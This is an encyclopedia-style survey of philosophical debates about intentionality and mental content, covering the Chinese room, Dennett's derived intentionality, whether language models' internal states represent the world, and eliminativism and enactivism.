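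1. Having a conscious experience is a concrete event with causes and effects.
2. Representing something is a relation to an abstract condition, and such a relation can't be a cause or an effect.
3. So having a conscious experience is not the same thing as representing something.

The condition in this example is that there is a yellow ball in front of you. You can represent this condition even when there is no ball, so Papineau takes it to be an abstract possibility. Alex Byrne questions the second premise. He points out that we might explain why someone heard three bangs by saying that the number of explosions was three, and three is an abstract object. Papineau answers that we can leave the number out. There was an explosion, another and another, and no more, and that is enough to cause three bangs.

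Papineau is a materialist, but this argument doesn't depend on materialism. It is most effective against those who think experience relates us to abstract properties or propositions. Kriegel avoids it by denying that representing is a relation, since people can think about things that don't exist. On his view, thinking about Bigfoot is a way of thinking, just as smiling broadly is a way of smiling and not a relation to a broad smile. He then argues that we can best understand these ways of thinking as kinds of experience. This gives a neat answer to Brentano's problem about non-existent objects, but it makes it harder to see how thoughts about real things connect to them.

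Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with Papineau that experience is intrinsic and not a relation to anything outside the mind. But she thinks he overlooks one of the two things people mean by representation. A state can set a condition for the world to meet, and it can also present something to the person who has it, like the contents of a thought bubble in a comic. She thinks Papineau overlooks the second. He says experience has a rich structure, with stable, object-like clusters of colour and shape. Mendelovici says these clusters are contents, because they are what we experience, and that an experience is true only if the world conforms to them.

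She supports this with the example of a brain in a vat that worries it may be one. It would not be comforted to learn that its experiences reliably correspond to states of the computer, and so count as true on a theory like Papineau's. It wants to know whether the world is the way it seems. Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken, but he doesn't understand what it could mean for the world to "conform" to experience. If experiences are nothing like things outside the mind, the world can't conform to them by resembling them. He thinks naturalistic theories can explain the brain's mistake in other ways.

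Mendelovici admits this is a serious difficulty for her view. If nothing in an experience reaches beyond it, she says, we cannot "claw our way out of our phenomenal prison". She suggests that we might refer directly to our experiences and the similarities among them, and use these to specify what the world would have to be like. Papineau objects that this would probably make an experience of a yellow ball true whenever something has the power to produce such experiences. The computer has that power, so the brain in the vat would be right. Mendelovici could also require the world to match the pattern of similarities among our experiences, but a computer that simulates balls and beaches in enough detail might have states with the same pattern.

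## Is our intentionality different in kind from a machine's?

Descartes thought that using words to suit the occasion was the only reliable outward sign of thought. He argued that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange them to fit the endless variety of situations people deal with. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now do this on almost any subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that these models have broken the practical link between using language and having the mental abilities we normally infer from it.

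Searle argued that no program could by itself give a machine thoughts about anything. Dennett agreed that a machine's intentionality is derived, but thought that ours is too. If Dennett is right, even our brain states lack the intrinsic content that Descartes attributed to ideas.

### Searle in the Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no. The story doesn't mention this, but they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs contained similar information and gave similar answers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story.

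Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with others by their shapes, and for handing some of them out of the room. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and he knows that those stories are about hamburgers.

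The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument in this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make anything that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, and used the room to support its third premise:

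1. Programs are purely formal, because they operate on symbols by their shape and not by their meaning.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Neither argument implies that machines can't think. Searle holds that brains are machines that think because of their biology, not because of any program they run.

### Could the whole room understand?

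The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols. The system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as your brain understands English even though none of its neurons does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

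This answer assumes that Searle must understand whatever any part of him understands. Jack Copeland denies this, because parts of your brain may solve difficult equations when you run to catch a cricket ball, even if you can't solve them yourself. David Cole imagines people outside asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies wouldn't describe Searle or express his opinions, so Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle. But this doesn't show that running the program creates understanding, since the replies might express only what the programmers had in mind.

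Searle also objects that the systems reply implies that a stomach understands things, since we can describe it as processing information, with food as its input. One might answer that a stomach doesn't respond sensibly to questions about restaurants. Searle replies that the Chinese symbols are questions only because people interpret them that way, and that we could also interpret food as information. He has a point if only form matters, because the same form fits many interpretations, but this is less clear if the system's causal connections with the world also matter.

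Both sides rely heavily on intuition. Searle finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand Chinese when the man alone does not. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible. The comparison gives us a reason to distrust Searle's intuition about such an enormous and slow system, but not to believe that the system understands.

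Each side has also accused the other of being Cartesian. Searle says that strong AI separates the mind from the brain much as dualism does, because the same program could run on water pipes or, in principle, on an immaterial soul. Larry Hauser answers that Searle reasons like Descartes when he concludes that he doesn't understand Chinese because it seems obvious to him that he doesn't.

### Giving the computer a body

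Some critics accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese but think that a robot might. They say that a computer in a body with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one, as a child does. Searle replies that this concedes his main claim, since it adds something to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

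Fodor agreed in 1980 that a program is not enough. He thought Searle had shown only that having a little man shuffle symbols is the wrong way to connect them causally to the world, and that a different connection might be the right one. Searle's reply also seems to assume that if the symbols were about hamburgers, he could tell. Externalists reject this. Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O in 1750, although he knew nothing about hydrogen. So the symbols could get their content from the robot's surroundings without Searle noticing. Fodor still has to say what the right connection is, and he has trouble doing so with his own theory of asymmetric dependence.

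Searle thinks brains produce intentionality biologically, as mammary glands produce milk. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But some simulations do produce the real thing: a machine that simulates a person adding 27 and 15 gets the actual sum. Searle and his critics disagree about whether simulated thinking is likewise actual thinking.

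David Chalmers parodies Searle's general argument by applying it to cakes. Recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. Chalmers argues that a running program, unlike a program on a shelf, is a physical process with effects of its own. Searle could accept the comparison and reply that a cake also needs the right ingredients, such as flour. However, he never identifies what brains have and computers lack. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think, as long as they have causal powers equal to a brain's, but doesn't say which of the brain's powers produce content.

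Zenon Pylyshyn pressed this difficulty by supposing that someone replaces your brain cells one by one with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking just as you do now. If Searle is right and the chips lack the relevant powers, at some point you would stop meaning anything by your words, although nobody listening could tell.

### A vending machine in Panama

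Dennett's case against Searle begins with a vending machine that American engineers built to accept US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state that Dennett calls Q. We can say loosely that Q means "this is a US quarter", and that the machine makes a mistake if a metal slug puts it into Q.

Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition as a US quarter. Its new owners keep it because it accepts quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and the same objects still put it into Q, but different ones now count as mistakes.

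| Object in the slot | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug of the same size and weight | Mistake | Mistake |

What Q means depends on what people want the machine for. If that is unclear, for instance while the machine is on its way to its new owners, examining its parts won't settle what Q means.

Searle can accept all this, because he thinks that machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett's next example is meant to bring us closer to the machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you enter a hibernation capsule and leave a robot to protect it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots, and it will make plans that you never thought of. Its purposes still derive from yours. But Richard Dawkins has described people as "survival machines"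 for their genes, and Dennett thinks that this puts us in the robot's position. His argument is roughly:

1. What the states of a designed thing mean depends on what they are for, and there is no deeper fact about what they mean.
2. Natural selection designed us.
3. So what our states mean depends on what selection favoured them for.
4. If several accounts of this are equally good, there is no fact about which of them gives the real meaning.

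Dennett applies the conclusion to a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have come across so far is methane. If we show them acetylene, another gas made of hydrogen and carbon, and they call it glug, have they made a mistake? We could take the word to mean methane or any gas of this general kind, and both are natural kinds. Someone who agrees with Putnam about "water" will expect one of these answers to be right. Dennett thinks neither is right until the tribe learns some chemistry and has to choose.

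### Who is on Searle's side?

In *Evolution, error, and intentionality*, an essay from the 1980s that Derek Partridge included in a 1990 collection, Dennett recalls how he noticed the disagreement. While he and Fodor were discussing a draft chapter of Fodor's *Psychosemantics*, Dennett suggested starting with a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such machines have only derived intentionality.

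Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, quotes the list of allies and opponents that Dennett then drew up. Dennett lists Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Burge and Kripke as believers in original intentionality. He puts himself on the other side with the Churchlands, Davidson, Haugeland, Millikan, Rorty and Stalnaker, and names Quine and Sellars as their predecessors.

Dennett's division depends on whether a philosopher thinks there is always a definite fact about content, not on where she thinks content comes from. He therefore groups Fodor and Dretske, who tried to explain content in terms of causes and functions, with Searle, who thinks such explanations fail. He puts Dretske and Millikan on opposite sides, although both appeal to natural selection. According to Dennett, his opponents are all convinced that when someone sees a horse-like animal, she is "really in one or the other"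 of the possible mental states, however hard it is to find out which.

Choi objects that a state can have a definite content even if that content has vague boundaries. In a series of objects that gradually changes from a chair to a pile of sawdust, no rule fixes exactly where the concept CHAIR stops applying, but it doesn't follow that nobody has definite thoughts about chairs. This objection weakens the argument from borderline cases, but it doesn't obviously help with "glug", because methane and acetylene are clearly different substances.

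### Can selection give us meaning without having any?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's claim that our intentionality is "derived from the intentionality of natural selection". This is puzzling because, as Dennett agrees, selection has no plans or foresight. If it has no intentionality, ours can't derive from it in the way a map's derives from the mapmaker. Even if selection completely explained why our thoughts have the contents they do, our intentionality would still be original, because it wouldn't come from any other intentionality. Dretske can therefore accept that our intentionality is original and that function explains it.

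Dennett (1993) argues in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that natural selection and human designers differ only in degree. Some engineers are dull and stuck in their habits, and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Others have insight into why one design is better than another, but no engineer always responds to the best reasons. This makes it plausible that there is no sharp line between processes that have purposes and processes that only seem to. But if so, Dennett should conclude that the distinction between original and derived intentionality is also a matter of degree, not that our intentionality is derived.

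Jonathan Bennett supports much of Dennett's work but thinks he conflates beliefs that aren't intrinsic with beliefs that are derived. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett accepts that what an animal believes depends on how it would behave in various surroundings, so its beliefs aren't intrinsic to it. It doesn't follow that they derive from anything else's purposes. People knew that dogs wanted food before anyone had thought of natural selection. Dennett could reply that people also knew about water before they knew it was H2O. But he claims that we can't attribute beliefs without assumptions about what evolution designed an animal to do, and people seem to have attributed beliefs without making those assumptions.

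Nanay raises a biological objection to Dennett's argument. Suppose an animal has two offspring. A mutation gives one a useful trait, the other dies, and the survivor passes the trait on to its own child. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain why the child has the trait, and that its uncle's death has nothing to do with it. On this view, selection removes some animals but doesn't explain the traits of those that remain. Neander answers that selection helps explain traits when changes build up over many generations. Nanay doesn't settle this dispute, but points out that Dennett's argument depends on a controversial claim in the philosophy of biology. Sober also argues that selection acts on populations, so it can explain how common a trait is but not why a particular individual has it. Nanay grants that this point doesn't threaten Dennett, who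 only needs selection to explain why humans in general have intentionality.

Choi's main objection concerns logic, where vagueness can't be the cause of the problem. Suppose Alice has only once dealt with a sentence of more than 50 words and symbols. It was a true conditional, but she judged it false. She may have made a mistake, or by "if" she may mean "quif", which works like "if" in shorter sentences but makes every longer one false. Dennett might say that she means "if", because selection favoured reasoning that leads from truths to truths. Choi replies that whether Alice's sentences are true depends on what her "if" means, so we can't use their truth to explain its meaning.

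The circle may be avoidable. Papineau, for example, explains the truth of a belief by the success of the actions it leads to, and we can say that someone found food without first interpreting her sentences. Yet this account wouldn't distinguish "if" from "quif" unless somebody's success had depended on very long conditionals. Kripke's example of addition and quaddition raises the same difficulty. Dennett can accept that nothing settles what Alice means, but it is harder to accept this about one's own use of "if" while using it to reason about the problem.

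### The intentional stance

Dennett thinks that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, and that we don't need to look for anything deeper. He calls treating it this way the intentional stance. We work out what the thing should believe in its situation and what it should want, and we predict that it will act to get what it wants. When we play against a chess computer, for example, we expect it to protect its queen, even if we know nothing about its program.

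The strategy also seems to work for a thermostat. We can say that it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks that closing a switch will warm it. Searle says that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't.

Bennett offers a better reason for excluding them. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does with one stimulus and one movement, so we gain nothing by adding that it wants food. Another animal might dig, climb or chase, in response to many different sights and smells. If the only thing these occasions have in common is that the animal could do something to get food, we need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern. A thermostat doesn't meet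 this requirement, which Bennett calls the unity condition. Dennett replies that one theorist may see a unified pattern where another sees a list of separate reflexes, which is true of borderline cases but not of a thermostat.

For Dennett, a creature has beliefs if the intentional stance *would* work as a strategy for predicting what it does, whether or not anyone adopts that stance. A person could make money by betting on what Alice will do next, and the pattern that makes this possible is there even if nobody bets. This avoids the regress that would arise if a creature had beliefs only because somebody interpreted it. Only a being with thoughts can interpret a creature, so each interpreter would need another interpreter.

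Even so, we have to use the notion of content to describe the strategy. We predict that Alice will take an umbrella by attributing to her the belief *that it will rain*. So the intentional stance gives us a test for having beliefs, but not a naturalistic theory of content. Dennett doesn't regard this as a failure, since he doubts that there is a special relation for such a theory to explain.

### Does a language model's "horse" mean horse?

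Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 story about an octopus has become a standard argument against language models. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the word with the fruit. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) takes the story as a challenge to the idea that a model trained only on text could represent anything other than text.

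A causal theory makes the challenge look serious. Suppose some state of a model occurs whenever the text mentions horses. Horses cause people to write "horse", and the word causes the state, so there is a causal chain from horses to the model. But Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the chain is loose. Fodor's theory also has its usual difficulty distinguishing distant causes from nearer ones. Horses would no longer cause the state if the word stopped causing it, but the word would still cause the state if horses stopped leading people to write about them. So the state may represent the word rather than horses.

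We know about Napoleon only through words and pictures, but our thoughts about him aren't thoughts about words. Many current models process images and sounds as well as text. If a single internal state responded to photographs of horses, to neighing and to the word for "horse" in several languages, a causal theorist would have a better reason to say that it represented horses. Researchers can test for such states directly.

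### What was the model trained to do?

A theory based on natural selection alone implies that language models represent nothing, since they didn't evolve. But Shea allows functions to come from learning through feedback, and Williams applies this idea to the two main stages of training. In the first stage, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and the training procedure adjusts it when it is wrong. In the second, which some models skip, people compare its answers, and further training favours the kinds of answers they prefer.

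Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write, but failed if its task is to give true answers. Williams argues that the first stage of training gives a model only the task of prediction, because a false but likely word scores just as well as a true one. The second stage can give it the task of answering truly, because people tend to reject answers for being false.

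This is a reasonable way to extend the theory, but people can reject only the falsehoods they notice, so one could equally say that the training favoured answers that seem true to the people judging them. The model's function would also depend on judgements that already have content, as in Dretske's example of a child whose teacher corrects her. That may make the model's intentionality derived, but then it is hard to see why much of what children learn at school doesn't have derived intentionality too.

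Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that theories like these explain what a representation is about but assume a system that is already organised to use representations. Wu distinguishes states that only capture statistical patterns in data from states that a system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and doubts that language models clearly have the second kind. It is hard to find evidence that would separate the two, since a brain cell, too, responds to content only by responding to physical signals that go with it. Wu also requires a mistake to count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. A frog that swallows a pellet might not meet this standard.

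Jumbly Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to answer a different question, whether the text a model produces is meaningful. On this theory, the words of a public language have functions because of how people have used them. A model that reproduces words in keeping with that history could therefore write a meaningful sentence about horses, even if no state inside it represents horses. Searle could accept this, since a sentence in a book is meaningful even though the book doesn't understand it.

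### Maps inside the model

We can describe the activity in one layer of a language model as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that words for similar colours produce points that lie close together, so the arrangement of the points roughly matches the similarities between the colours. They have also used such points to recover the locations of cities and the order of historical events.

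On a structural theory, this is a promising start, but such matches are common and prove little by themselves. Williams stresses that the model's states could instead represent patterns in the text, and match the colours only as a side effect. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, so the patterns in their writing match the colours too.

Williams therefore asks two further questions. The first is whether the relations between the states affect what the model does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that some models get from a country to its capital by adding a list of numbers to their internal activity. They took the list that led from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it when the model was about to answer "China", and the model answered "Beijing" instead. The procedure had no effect in 37% of cases, but it worked often enough to suggest that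 the models use these relations.

The second question is whether the model succeeds because its states match the world or because they match the text. In 2023 Chen and colleagues altered the activity of two models so that it fitted a city's true location better or worse. Worsening the fit made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, while improving it helped only a little. This suggests that the match with geography matters. However, Williams notes that the researchers didn't vary the match with patterns in text in the same way, and that they marked the answers for truth although these models had learned only to predict words.

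Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's states to fit either the real capitals or the most common pairings, and see which change improves its performance more. For a model that has only learned to predict text, performance would mean predicting likely words. If fitting the real capitals improved these predictions more, this would be strong evidence that the model uses facts about the world to predict what people will write.

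In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when some work with text and others with images. The researchers suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement between models doesn't settle what their states are about, any more than a match between three brain cells and three places does. They also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Correcting for this removed much of the agreement, although more local agreement generally remained.

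### If only conscious states are about things

Terence Horgan instead concludes from the Chinese room that original intentionality requires conscious experience. On this view, better cameras or maps would not be enough. A language model could track the locations of cities and use them to answer questions, but unless it had experiences, its states would be about cities only in a derived or looser sense.

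We would then need evidence of consciousness, and a model's own statements are a poor source of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English and later, when asked about Searle's argument, said that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have written both kinds of sentence many times, so a model trained on their writing might produce either one whether or not it was conscious. Freire and colleagues call the impression of a mind behind such text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

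Making understanding depend on something that no behaviour could reveal also makes it hard to explain how understanding evolved. If a creature without experiences could behave exactly as we do, natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over the imitation. Searle would answer that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

Dennett would look at behaviour, but fluent conversation wouldn't be enough for him either. He would ask whether attributing beliefs to a model lets us predict what it will do in many circumstances, including ones unlike its training. For example, if a model produced the sentence "The bridge is closed", we could check whether its routes also avoided the bridge, whether its replies to a driver heading for the bridge mentioned the closure, and whether its routes changed when the bridge reopened. If the model passed these checks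 reliably, Dennett would say that it believed the bridge was closed, while Searle would say that it only behaved as if it did.

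## Does explaining the mind require inner states with content?

Descartes and most naturalists disagree about what gives inner representations their content, but they agree that people think by means of them. Eliminativists hold that there are no beliefs or other states with content. Radical enactivists deny only that perception and skilled action involve content. Deflationists accept inner representations but deny that a special relation connects them with what they are about.

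### Quine's linguist

In Quine's example of the rabbit and its undetached parts, a linguist is learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai", so she writes down "rabbit". To rule out "undetached rabbit part", she could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If he says yes, the word seems to mean the whole animal, because an ear and a foot are different parts.

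But to ask this question, she must already have translated the local word for "same". Another linguist might translate it as "belongs to the same animal as", and then the man would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine held that with enough adjustments like this, two linguists could write manuals of translation that fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict. He argued roughly as follows:

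1. What people mean depends on how they are disposed to speak and act.
2. Conflicting translations can fit all of these dispositions.
3. So there is no fact about which translation is correct.
4. To report what a speaker believes, we have to translate it into a sentence of our own.
5. So there is no fact about exactly what she believes.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence doesn't settle theories in physics either, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that the choice of translation would stay open even if we knew every physical fact.

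Quine thought we couldn't manage without talk of beliefs in daily life, but he wanted to leave it out of a scientific description of what there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he thought we identify and describe reality within science and not in some prior philosophy, so this was more than a preference about vocabulary. He wrote of mental states, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* quotes this remark, but his view is less drastic than it sounds because, as the entry adds, he saw no real difference between replacing mental states with bodily states and identifying the two.

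A realist about content can reply that natural selection distinguishes rabbits from their parts. In an online discussion that began with Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Dan Ryder argued that selection favoured our visual system for tracking whole objects, because the most natural causal explanation of its success mentions objects. Similarly, physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. This answer is reasonable for rabbit parts, since anyone who rejects it will have trouble with causal explanation everywhere. It is less helpful when both descriptions belong to a good explanation. For example, Ken Aizawa pointed out in the same discussion that our ancestors' eyes may have led them to fruit by representing red, roundish things.

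### Are beliefs like demons or like light?

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory. Philosophers call this theory folk psychology. It includes generalisations such as that people who want something, and believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, tend to do that action. Sellars's character Jones invented a theory of this kind, but Sellars thought it was correct. The argument against it goes like this:

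1. Beliefs and desires are things that folk psychology posits to explain behaviour.
2. Folk psychology is radically mistaken.
3. If a theory is radically mistaken, the things it posits don't exist.
4. So there are no beliefs or desires.

Paul and Patricia Churchland gave several reasons to think folk psychology is mistaken. It has hardly changed for centuries, and it doesn't explain dreams, mental illness, memory or learning. Folk physics and folk biology turned out to be badly wrong, and their subjects are easier to understand than the mind. Patricia Churchland added that beliefs seem to have parts arranged like the words in a sentence, whereas neuroscientists find spreading activity and patterns of firing in the brain.

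A theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being false, and many people accept that beliefs exist without thinking that the brain contains anything like sentences. Folk psychology also makes good predictions. If a friend phones to say that she will be on the three o'clock train, you can usually predict where she will be at three, which would be extremely difficult from a description of her neurons. The Churchlands reply that a false theory can make good predictions. Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets using epicycles, which don't exist.

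Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, accept that the eliminativist argument is valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Eliminativists don't need this premise, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cherubs don't belong to a scientific theory either, and this is no reason to think that they exist. Eliminativists need only show that nothing comes close to meeting the requirements of our concept of belief.

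Doctors stopped believing in demons when they found other explanations for the behaviour blamed on demons. But physicists kept believing in light when they discovered that it was electromagnetic radiation, although many earlier ideas about it were wrong. If neuroscientists find states that carry information about a person's surroundings and combine with her needs to guide her actions, beliefs will look more like light than demons. Lycan observes that nobody accepts eliminativism about belief without qualification, and that even the Churchlands endorsed it only as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

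### Rosenberg's rats

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, thinks that neuroscientists have since found the better theory that eliminativists needed. A patient known as HM could no longer form many kinds of new belief after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. Researchers later found place cells in the hippocampus of rats, and nearby cells that respond to the animal's direction and speed. By recording such cells, they can work out the rat's position and predict which path it will take. Rosenberg's argument is roughly:

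1. These cells do for a rat what beliefs about its surroundings are supposed to do.
2. We can explain how they do it by the order and strength of their firing, without mentioning content.
3. So the rat has no states that are about anything.
4. Human brains contain the same kinds of cells in similar arrangements.
5. So humans have no states that are about anything either.

Rosenberg takes the same view of history. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *Self Defeat, Inconsistency and the Debunking of Science*, quotes his description of the French diplomat Talleyrand speaking in a palace. A historian would explain Talleyrand's words by what he wanted and believed. Rosenberg mentions only circuits that stimulate other circuits until Talleyrand's throat, tongue and lips move.

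We can explain the rat's cells without mentioning content, but that is a weak reason to conclude that they have none. We can describe how every muscle fibre in a heart contracts without mentioning pumping, but hearts still pump. A list of which cells fired also doesn't explain why the rat reaches food instead of a wall. To explain that, we have to mention how the firing corresponds to places around the rat.

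Rosenberg accepts this correspondence and Shea's account of how neuroscientists use the word "representation", but he denies that representations in this sense are about anything. He points out that Shea sets aside consciousness, justification, giving reasons to other people and sentence-like structure. But Shea sets them aside as complications that arise for a person's beliefs, not as requirements for content. A rat's inner state could lack all four and still be wrong about where the food is.

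Most people would say they can tell that their own thoughts are about things. Rosenberg answers with an experiment adapted from Horgan and Tienson. If you read the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs" aloud, they probably sound like noise. But "to dog" can mean to follow, so you can also read them as a sentence saying that dogs that are followed by other dogs themselves follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the second experience differs because it has content. Rosenberg thinks it differs only in the mental images or other inner items that pass through your mind. But if you imagine dogs following one another, your image seems to be of dogs, so he still has to explain away its apparent content.

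### Does eliminativism refute itself?

A common objection concerns what eliminativists are doing when they state their view:

1. Nobody can assert something without believing it.
2. Eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs.
3. So they have at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

The claim that there are no beliefs isn't contradictory in itself. It was presumably true of the earth before there was any life. Eliminativists reject the objection that asserting the claim requires belief, because that assumption comes from the folk psychology they want to replace. DeLancey's lecture notes, *PHL471*, include Churchland's comparison of the objection with a bad defence of vitalism, the view that living things contain a non-physical vital spirit. A vitalist might argue that a biologist who denies that there is a vital spirit must be dead if she is right, and so can't be making a claim.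 This begs the question by assuming that life requires a vital spirit.

The comparison answers the simple objection, but the two cases differ in an important way. Biologists can explain what being alive involves without mentioning a vital spirit. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, complains that Rosenberg never explains what happens in someone's brain when she accepts a scientific theory, if she doesn't form a belief. Until eliminativists can explain this, it is hard to know what they want us to do with their own theory.

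In 1990 Boghossian gave a more sophisticated version of the objection. He argued that the best arguments against the content of thoughts apply equally to the content of sentences, since in both cases having content means having truth conditions. If the arguments succeed, the sentence "Nothing has content" has no truth conditions and can't be true. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that this still begs the question, because many eliminativists deny that language works by truth conditions. Devitt and Rey admitted that finding another account of language is difficult, but thought this made eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent.

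Rosenberg looks for such an account in Brian Skyrms's models of how signalling evolves. Suppose one animal can see whether a hawk or a snake is near, and its companion can either hide or climb. At first they make and answer calls at random. If hiding saves them from hawks and climbing saves them from snakes, selection or learning can favour one call that goes with hawks and hiding, and another that goes with snakes and climbing. The animals come to coordinate their behaviour even if neither has any thoughts.

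Rosenberg concludes that language can function without content. But Millikan holds that calls like these have content, as a beaver's splash does. Rosenberg says that teleosemantic theories came close to explaining content, although he thinks they explained only an illusion of it. Because "illusion" seems to imply misrepresentation, he redefines it as behaviour that fails to match certain features of the surroundings.

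Rosenberg has more trouble with truth. One option is to treat "is true" as a way of repeating what someone has said, so that calling "snow is white" true just amounts to saying that snow is white. Boghossian objects that denying that a meaningful sentence has truth conditions requires a richer notion of truth. Rosenberg replies that the paradoxes about truth should make us less confident in any such notion. But he grants that he still needs a way to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology. He suggests that successful theories share a real property that nobody has yet identified, which he calls "eurt" ("true" spelled backwards).

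### Minds without content

Enactivists explain minds by how organisms act in their surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012) takes this further by denying that basic minds, which include those of most animals and much of ours, have any content. They think naturalistic theories face a "hard problem of content":

1. The information that exists in nature before language is covariation, which means that one thing varies reliably with another.
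2. Covariation isn't content, because it can't be true or false.
3. Naturalistic theories have found nothing that turns covariation into content.
4. So we have no good reason to attribute content to minds that lack language.

The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, so a forester can use the rings to find out how old it is. A drought and a late burst of growth can produce two rings in one year. If the forester then gets the age wrong, the mistake is the forester's, because the tree makes no claim about its age.

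Hutto and Myin replace content with interactions between an organism and its surroundings. For example, a cricketer can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land if he keeps adjusting his running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed. Hutto and Myin can also accept that natural selection has shaped a frog's response so that it is aimed at flies, even though the frog doesn't represent them as flies, food or anything else. According to a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they reserve content for creatures with substantial conceptual abilities that depend on a public language.

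Philosophers who reject representation but keep intentionality must separate being directed at something from representing it, although many philosophers treat these as the same. Roy (2015), in *Anti-Cartesianism and Anti-Brentanism*, argues that Brentano's notion of intentionality is essentially representational, so critics of Descartes who reject representation can't simply keep it. He thinks finding a kind of intentionality without representation is much harder than it looks.

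Defenders of teleosemantics agree that covariation isn't content. They add functions to explain how a signal can be wrong, and Millikan's theory starts from what has to be true for the user of a signal to succeed, rather than from covariation. Hutto and Myin can answer that failing to perform a function isn't the same as being false, since a heart that stops beating has failed without misrepresenting anything.

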